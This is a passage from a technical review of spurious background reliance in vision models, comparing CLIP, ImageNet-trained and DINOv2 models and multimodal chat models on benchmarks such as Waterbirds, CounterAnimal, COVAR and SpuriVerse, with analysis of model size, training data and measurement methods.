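The gains are smaller on some other tests, particularly where ordinary training already does well. Spawrious consists of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, with different combinations of breed and setting in training and testing. In one of its easier versions, AutoBackSwap scored 88.9% on the worst group and ordinary training scored 89.1%. In a harder version, AutoBackSwap scored 72.5% and ordinary training scored 34.5%.

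### DINOv2 and two-stage masking

DINOv2 does well on Waterbirds despite its larger gap on ImageNet-9. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* reports that a DINOv2 ViT-B has a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% with frozen weights and 95.8% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone puts it above earlier methods designed to reduce background reliance, such as group DRO at 90.6%. The same architecture pretrained on ImageNet doesn't reach that level.

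DINOv2 may recognise birds very well without using the scene any less. Image size may also contribute, because more pixels make small details of the bird easier to see. Aniraj and colleagues used Waterbirds images 518 pixels on a side, more than twice the 224 they used for ImageNet.

In their test with 200 bird species, fine-tuning has the opposite effect and makes DINOv2 less accurate on unfamiliar backgrounds. A likely reason is that the Waterbirds training set contains 240 counterexamples, so fine-tuning on it can teach the network not to rely on backgrounds. The training photographs for the 200 species show birds in their natural surroundings, so fine-tuning on them does much less to discourage background reliance.

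The two-stage model, which passes only the object's patches to a second transformer, reaches 97.0% on Waterbirds. When classifying 200 species, it scores 86.2% on unfamiliar backgrounds, 9.6 points higher than frozen DINOv2 and 17.8 points higher than fine-tuned DINOv2. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs is about 90%, between those of the two DINOv2 models.

Masking accounts for most of this improvement. In a test with 200 species, accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds was 76.0% without the second stage, 83.7% with a frozen second stage and 86.1% when the researchers fine-tuned it as well. The network also has to apply the mask before self-attention mixes object and background. Even with perfect hand-made masks, a network that applied them after processing the whole image scored only 84.0% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 97.2% when it applied them at the start.

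Aniraj and colleagues estimate that the two-stage model needs about 30% more computation than an ordinary ViT-B if the object covers 30% of the picture.

### Model size compared with direct interventions

Zaazou and Thomas also applied their method to larger encoders, which allows a rough comparison of the effect of encoder size with that of training to reduce background reliance. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before and after each change. ViT-H is a larger transformer than ViT-L.

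| Change | Matching backgrounds in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP from ViT-B to ViT-H, both with averaged outputs | 100% | 90.6% | 94.0% |
| SigLIP 2 from ViT-B to ViT-H, both with averaged outputs | 100% | 92.4% | 95.6% |
| Averaged outputs for CLIP ViT-B | 100% | 24.5% | 91.8% |
| AutoBackSwap for ResNet-50 | 100% | 33.4% | 92.2% |
| Counterexamples added for ResNet-50 | From 100% to 95% | 38.4% | 73.8% |
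| Final layer of ResNet-50 retrained | 95% | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Two-stage masking instead of fine-tuned DINOv2 | 95% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

Going from CLIP's ViT-B to ViT-H adds just over three percentage points, while training ViT-B with averaged outputs adds 67. The size comparison starts near 100%, where there is less room to improve, but the difference remains large on the probit scale, where the larger encoder gains 0.24 and the training gains 2.08. Size still matters, since the larger encoder removes more than a third of the remaining errors.

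Both model sizes in this comparison had already had background training, so it doesn't show how much size would help without it. Pham and colleagues' result gives a rough idea for ResNets. They gained at most 18 points by going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, about half of what Kirichenko and colleagues gained by making 5% of the training images counterexamples. The two studies used different training settings, which can affect results a great deal. Even for ordinary training of a ResNet-50 on the standard dataset, worst-group accuracy ranges from 68.8% to 74.9% across three of these papers.

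Scores for CLIP models that classify from class names vary too much to show an effect of size. Roder and Schweighofer report 31.5% for the very large OpenCLIP ViT-bigG, Zaazou and Thomas report 51.3% for a ViT-B/16, and Rubinstein and colleagues report 83.6% for a ViT-L/14 before masking. ViT-bigG's average accuracy was only 60.0% on this two-class task, so the names "landbird" and "waterbird" may be as much of a problem for it as the backgrounds.

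## How CLIP and ImageNet models handle objects in unusual surroundings

Most of the tests so far use edited images, and the editing itself can cause a network to fail. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses CounterAnimal, a set of unedited photographs of animals in more and less common surroundings. The paper concludes that models trained on ImageNet labels are more robust to unusual backgrounds than CLIP models, even though CLIP models learn from hundreds of times as many images.

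### The photographs in CounterAnimal

The photographs come from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. The researchers chose animals that are also ImageNet classes and downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each. They removed damaged or mislabelled photographs and any where the animal was largely hidden or filled less than half of the picture. Then they labelled each background by hand as water, snow, grass, sky and so on.

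To find which backgrounds affect recognition, the researchers tested a CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the 400 million captioned images of LAION-400M, by having it choose among the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each animal, they classed photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy as easy and those with the background that gave the lowest as hard. They kept only animals for which the two accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points, which left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 56.9% of dung beetles on earth and 17.0% on a person's hand.

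The hard backgrounds tend to be rarer in CLIP's training data. Wang and colleagues checked this in LAION-5B, a larger version of the same web collection. They looked up the 100 images that best matched each animal's name and counted the backgrounds. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their count. For polar bears, they found 17 images with snow and one with grass.

But the animals' poses also differ between the two sets. A flamingo in the sky is flying, while one in water is usually standing, and a vulture in a tree has its wings folded. CounterAnimal has no control like Mixed-Same to separate the effect of pose from the effect of the background.

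### Model size and training data

The next table shows CLIP models of increasing size, all trained on LAION-2B, which has about 2 billion captioned images. The drop is accuracy on the easy photographs minus accuracy on the hard ones, weighting every animal equally. The probit gaps are calculated from the published accuracies, as for ImageNet-9.

| CLIP model | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Probit gap |
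|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 0.54 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 0.50 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 0.45 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 0.49 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 0.42 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the drop shrinks by almost half and the probit gap by almost a quarter. If ViT-bigG had kept ViT-B/16's probit gap, its drop would have been 14.5 points. Better recognition of the animals could therefore explain 5.5 points of the 9.4-point reduction, but not the rest. The decrease in the probit gap is also about three times what sampling error would typically produce.

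OpenAI's own CLIP models show less of a trend. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, the drop shrinks from 16.5 to 15.1 points, but the probit gap rises from 0.45 to 0.52.

Averages also hide large differences between animals. Among the models trained on LAION-400M, going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 reduces the drop in accuracy for ostriches from 22.1 points to 2.1, but increases it for garter snakes from 48.3 points to 67.4. The larger model recognises 85.9% of garter snakes on grass and 18.5% on bare earth.

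More data alone made little difference. Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, which has about a fifth as many images, reduced the drop from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger collection may have the same biases as a smaller one. For example, if most photos of polar bears on the web show them on snow, collecting more photos doesn't change the proportion.

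In one of their comparisons, however, the model trained on more images had a smaller drop. A ViT-B/16 trained on a 140-million-image subset of DataComp-1B dropped 21.7 points, while one trained on the full collection, about ten times as large, dropped 16.1. The second model also trained for about ten times as long, so the extra images may not explain the whole difference.

Filtering data seems to help more than adding data. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B keep only image-caption pairs that pass strict filters. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B loses 9.4 points in unusual surroundings and one trained on DFN-2B loses 10.2, compared with 16.0 for LAION-2B. Much of this improvement comes from higher overall accuracy, since the probit gaps are closer together, at 0.40, 0.47 and 0.50 respectively. For ViT-B/16, the filtered datasets give probit gaps of 0.49 and 0.50, slightly smaller than LAION-2B's 0.54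 but larger than the 0.45 of OpenAI's model.

### CLIP compared with ImageNet models

Among the models trained on ImageNet labels, the drop ranges from 20.3 points for AlexNet (2012) to 7.7 for ConvNeXt-L. Their probit gaps range from 0.52 to 0.34. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet drops 10.0 points, while the five CLIP models with the same architecture drop between 14.4 and 20.9. Wang and colleagues use comparisons like this one to support their claim that ImageNet models are more robust.

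The difference is much smaller between models that do equally well on the easy photographs. ConvNeXt-L recognises 89.1% of these and drops by 7.7 points, while the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp recognises 89.3% and drops by 9.4. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 and the ImageNet-trained VGG-11 both recognise about 73%, but here the CLIP model has the smaller drop (16.5 points against 17.3).

The phrasing used with the class names explains part of the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues normally gave CLIP one phrase per class, "A photo of" followed by the name. When they averaged over 80 phrases instead, the DataComp model's drop shrank to 8.4 points, within a point of ConvNeXt-L's. For the CLIP model used to select the photographs, the drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points, which they took as a sign that the selection had been fitted mainly to the phrase rather than to that model.

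The selection also puts CLIP models at a disadvantage. The photographs count as hard because a CLIP model failed on them, and other CLIP models, with similar training images, will tend to fail on the same ones. To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to select the backgrounds. The new set often pairs an animal with a different hard background, such as rock instead of water for ostriches. The table compares the two selections, with probit gaps in brackets.

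| Model | Training data | Drop, selected with CLIP | Drop, selected with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 15.4 (0.48) | 27.7 (0.79) |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 (0.36) | 18.4 (0.61) |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 7.7 (0.34) | 12.7 (0.53) |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 20.0 (0.54) | 16.5 (0.43) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 9.4 (0.40) | 11.8 (0.48) |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, 384 pixels | DFN-5B | 6.6 (0.31) | 9.4 (0.48) |

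The ranking reverses, with CLIP's ViT-B/16 dropping less than the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 and the DataComp model dropping slightly less than ConvNeXt-L. Averaged over the two selections, ConvNeXt-L drops 10.2 points and the DataComp model 10.6, so neither kind of training has a clear advantage. Each kind of model does worse on the backgrounds selected for misleading its own kind, much as the choice of standard test determined which models looked robust in Shi and colleagues' comparison.

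Even on the original photographs, a CLIP model, the ViT-H/14 with 384×384-pixel input, has the smallest drop. With the 80 phrases, its drop is only 4.2 points. Wang and colleagues' claim holds for the average model in their comparison, but not for the best ones.

The CounterAnimal paper's interpretation is more careful than the headline claim. The dataset was built to expose cues that CLIP models learn, and the paper presents the second selection as evidence that the two kinds of training data contain different misleading cues. That conclusion fits the results well, and it also means that a model can look robust to backgrounds because nobody has yet searched for the ones that mislead it.

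The second selection also weakens the evidence that larger CLIP models rely less on backgrounds. On those photographs, the drop still shrinks from 16.5 points for the LAION-2B ViT-B/16 to 12.4 for ViT-bigG, but the probit gaps do not shrink with model size (0.43, 0.47, 0.43, 0.54 and 0.45, from the smallest model to the largest). The trend on the original photographs may arise partly because those were selected using a small CLIP model, whose particular weaknesses are probably more like those of ViT-B/16 than those of ViT-bigG.

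### The theorem on CLIP

Wang and colleagues also prove that CLIP training can produce a model that depends on the background. They simplify each image-caption pair to two features, one for the object and one for the background:

object feature = y + noise with standard deviation σ₁

background feature = μa + noise with standard deviation σ₂.

Here y is the label, +1 or −1, and a is the label that the background favours. y and a agree with probability p. The object's signal strength is fixed at 1, so μ is the background's signal strength relative to the object's.

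The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The background almost always matches the label in training, so p is close to 1.
- The background is the less noisy feature (σ₂ < σ₁).
- The background's signal is also the stronger one, with μ ≥ (σ₁² + 2)/2.
- The image and text encoders are linear, and they train on a simplified version of CLIP's objective.
- The images and captions have at least as many dimensions, roughly speaking, as there are training pairs.

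Under these conditions, and with enough training pairs, the error rate on images with a mismatched background is almost certain to be at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where

κ = (σ₁² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ₁²)²σ₁² + (2μp − 1)²σ₂²).

If σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = 0.5, μ = 2 and p is almost 1, then κ = (3 − 4)/√(4 + 2.25) = −0.4, and the model misclassifies at least 65.5% of mismatched images. Its accuracy on matching images is at least 97.7%, according to a companion formula.

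These assumptions make the background the stronger, cleaner cue and almost always right, so nearly any training method would probably learn it. Real photographs may not meet these assumptions. For ptarmigans, a kind of grouse, Wang and colleagues counted 13 images with the easy background, snow, and 15 with the hard one, grass. The theorem also includes no comparison with training on class labels, so it can't explain why ImageNet models would do better than CLIP.

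The researchers compared CLIP's objective with ordinary fine-tuning on labels, using CLIP models and images of objects on coloured backgrounds. Each of nine classes had its own background colour in 80% of the training images. CLIP's objective gave no real advantage once the colours changed, even when the captions named the background colour. To rule out a weak text encoder as the reason, the researchers also trained networks on coloured digits with captions that described digit and colour perfectly. The two objectives again gave similar results. CLIP's objective therefore seems neither to protect against misleading backgrounds nor to make the problem worse.

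### How many errors come from the background

Users of CounterAnimal usually treat the drop in accuracy as a measure of background reliance. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, describes it as a sign that CLIP bases its prediction partly on the background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, object that accuracy can't show whether a model relies on the background. CLIP may identify an animal correctly because of the background, as when it recognises a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, by the water around it. It may also base a wrong answer on the animal itself, as when it labels a jaguar a cheetah.

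The method tries to identify which part of the image led to each answer. It groups the image's patches into clusters with similar representations, such as fur, grass and sky. Then it masks one cluster at a time from self-attention in every layer and measures how much the match between the image and the predicted class name falls. Clusters whose masking causes a large fall get a high weight on a heat map. A separate program outlines the objects, and an error counts as background-driven if the heat map overlaps mainly with the area outside them. For the remaining errors, the chat model GPT-4o judges whether the right and wrong classes look alike.

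Agarwal and colleagues applied this method to a CLIP ViT-B/16, which misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. With it, they attributed 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones to the background. In about 60% of all the errors, the model confused animals that look alike. They conclude that the background explains little of the difference between the two sets.

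These percentages must be shares of the errors, not of all photographs, because otherwise the look-alike errors alone would exceed the total error rate. Multiplying them by the error rates gives background errors on 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. The shares are nearly the same, as Agarwal and colleagues emphasise, but background errors are about 70% more frequent on the hard photographs. This 1.4-point increase accounts for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point rise in the total error rate.

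However, the method probably undercounts errors caused by the background, because it detects backgrounds that support the wrong answer but misses those that fail to support the right one. Suppose a black swan's appearance gives 3.0 units of evidence for "black swan" and 3.2 for "black stork", and water adds 0.5 for the swan. The model then correctly chooses the swan on water, by 3.5 to 3.2, but chooses the stork on bare ground, by 3.2 to 3.0. The change of background caused the error, but the heat map for "black stork" covers the bird, so the method attributes the error to the object. This is most likely to happen with look-alike species, because a small amount of evidence from the surroundings can decide between them.

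The outlines cause a further undercount. The researchers had the outlining program mark both the named animal and "foreground objects", so a bucket next to the animal counts as foreground. If the bucket causes the model's error, the method doesn't attribute that error to the background, although the bucket lies outside the labelled object.

Otherwise, the heat maps do seem to find the regions that support a given answer. When the researchers replaced pixels with noise, starting with those the heat map ranked highest, CLIP's accuracy fell faster than with any other attribution method they tried. The automatic outlines also overlapped closely with hand-drawn ones. A tenth is best read as a low estimate of how much the background contributes to CounterAnimal's drop, and the full drop as a high one, since it also reflects differences in pose, size and viewpoint.

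### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark, COVAR, to vary the background separately from these other factors. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including vehicles and furniture as well as animals, and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track. This gave 33,000 images. They also made eleven further versions of each image, changing the object's size, the viewpoint, the rotation and so on, which brought the total to 396,000.

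A CLIP ViT-B/16 was 23.8 percentage points less accurate on the 33,000 edited images than on the original photographs, though the editing itself may have caused some of that drop. Its wrong answers often fit the setting. It labelled a barn spider on a beach as a crab, and an elephant on a railway track as a freight car after the researchers had shrunk the elephant. Averaged over all the images with railway tracks, CLIP's predictions strongly favoured trains, whatever the object.

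The researchers tested 18 variants of CLIP and SigLIP, ten of which are in the table. The last two columns show the percentage of all images with a background-driven error, calculated by multiplying the background's share of the errors by the error rate.

| CLIP model | Training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background's share of errors | Background errors, all images | Background errors, shrunken objects |
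|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% | 24.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 23.3% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% | 21.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% | 38.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% | 22.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 20.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 29.8% |
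| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 25.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% | 21.6% |
| ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% | 18.5% |

For objects of normal size, larger models make background errors about as often as smaller ones. The rate is between 6.5% and 6.8% for the three LAION-2B models, and nearly equal for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The larger models are more accurate because they make fewer errors of other kinds. This agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' view that size alone doesn't remove background reliance.

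Using a larger model helps somewhat more when the object is small. Among the LAION-2B models, background errors on small objects fall from 24.8% of images to 21.7% with model size. All the models make these errors far more often on shrunken objects, as one would expect if a small object supplies less evidence. Some of the increase may be an artefact of the method, though, because an evenly spread heat map overlaps more with the background when the object is smaller.

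Changing the viewpoint also raises the number of background errors, although their share of all errors stays about the same. For the DataComp ViT-L/14, accuracy falls from 62.2% to 30.3%, and the percentage of images with a background error doubles, from 5.9% to 11.9%. Background errors go from 15.7% to 17.1% of all errors, and Agarwal and colleagues describe the effect of viewpoint as a general weakness rather than a background problem. Still, an unfamiliar view of an object may leave the background with more influence, as fog did in the two-cue model.

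Agarwal and colleagues also report that models trained on filtered data such as DataComp-1B rely less on backgrounds. This holds for ViT-L/14, where the DataComp model makes fewer background errors than the LAION-2B and OpenAI models, and for ViT-B/16, where it makes fewer than OpenAI's. It does not hold for ViT-B/32, where the DataComp model makes background errors on 10.4% of images and OpenAI's on 7.3%, even though the DataComp model takes slightly larger images (256 pixels against 224).

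Patch size, the number after the slash in a model's name, doesn't have a consistent effect either. Among models trained on DataComp, those with smaller patches make far fewer background errors, but OpenAI's two models perform about equally on objects of normal size.

### Internal components of CLIP models

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for misleading cues inside CLIP instead of in the image. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's output as a combination of components, only a few of which are active for any one image (here, at most 64 of 30,000). Many components correspond to something recognisable, such as a colour, an object or a drawing style.

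For a given class name, they estimated how much each component adds to the match between image and name. They then looked for images that matched a name strongly without belonging to the class, and flagged components whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above the average for real members of the class. After checking the flagged components by hand, they identified 232 kinds of failure. Most involved language, such as "crane" matching both the bird and the machine, and 21 involved writing in the picture. The other 57 were misleading visual cues, the category that would include backgrounds.

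Larger CLIP models were better at scoring real members of a class above the misleading images. But the researchers had found the failures with a ViT-B/16, so a larger model would probably do better on them even if it had just as many failures of its own. This selection problem, which CounterAnimal shares, makes the result weak evidence that size reduces background reliance. The largest model, a ViT-H/14, was also trained on different images.

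They also found that CLIP models that classified from class names resisted misleading visual cues better than linear heads trained on ImageNet images, even though both used the same encoder. The test included 50 cues already known from ImageNet. A head trained on ImageNet can learn such cues from the labels, so the result fits the finding that ImageNet models do worse on backgrounds selected with an ImageNet model. More detailed class descriptions helped with ambiguous names but did not change how well the models resisted the misleading cues.

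### Multimodal chat models

Many chat models that accept images use an encoder from the CLIP family, so they could inherit its reliance on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal. They asked each model for the main object in the picture and compared the probabilities it assigned to 20 easily confused names. Accuracy dropped by 8.3 points for MiniGPT-4 and 10.0 for LLaVA-1.5, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 on the same names.

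The chat models' smaller drops don't show that they use the background less. They recognised only 48.0% and 40.1% of the animals in the easy photographs, while the CLIP model recognised 86.4%. A model that has trouble naming species makes many errors unrelated to the background. In the two-cue model, these errors act like extra noise, which shrinks the measured effects of both the background and the object.

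Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 later models on a wider range of misleading cues. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out the errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each error, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

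The next table shows how four pairs of related models performed on the generated pictures with the misleading cue and on ordinary questions from the same sources. Guessing would give the right answer 40.7% of the time.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Pictures with a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 73.1% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 78.2% | 38.1% |
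| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 79.8% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 77.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.6% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 47.0% |
| o4-mini | 82.0% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 85.5% | 50.0% |

Model size has no consistent effect. The larger Llama model does better than the smaller one on ordinary questions but worse on the misleading pictures, the two Qwen models are about equal, and GPT-4o does far better than GPT-4o mini. The differences between the two columns are a poor measure of reliance on the cues, because the columns use different questions and the ordinary ones may be easier. A better control would be the generated pictures without the cue, which Yang and colleagues used to select questions.

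All 15 models scored below chance on the 124 original photographs, but this is less worrying because the test used only questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, while the smaller Llama model and the larger Qwen model each scored 37.9%.

Background context, such as a lake that makes a person seem wet, is only one of four categories that together make up 30% of the questions. The most prominent thing in the picture misleads the model in another 37%. In the remaining 33%, what misleads it is an object that often accompanies the wrong answer, such as ski poles carried by someone out walking.

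Yang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's errors on generated pictures by warning it that the picture might contain misleading features and asking it to describe them before answering. This prompt raised its accuracy on these pictures from 42.9% to 58.1% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only two points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the warning raised accuracy on the generated pictures to 48.4%. In many of these cases, then, the model could detect the evidence for the right answer but gave it too little weight.

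Fine-tuning helped more but also did more harm. After the smaller Qwen model was trained on generated pictures with misleading cues, its accuracy on original photographs with cues it hadn't trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%, since cues that mislead on a few selected questions are often useful on the rest. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained on Mixed-Rand.

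In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) tested chat models on questions that require comparing several real scenes. The models reported objects that weren't there more often when the scene contained similar ones, and the researchers suspect that the models were relying on which objects usually appear together. Larger models did modestly better, while models trained on several images at a time improved more.

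The newest models in Yang and colleagues' test, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from the first half of 2025, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. Comparable results for 2026 chat models are hard to find. A test like CounterAnimal would suit these newer models if researchers chose the photographs without using any of the models being compared, for instance by how often each background appears with each animal.
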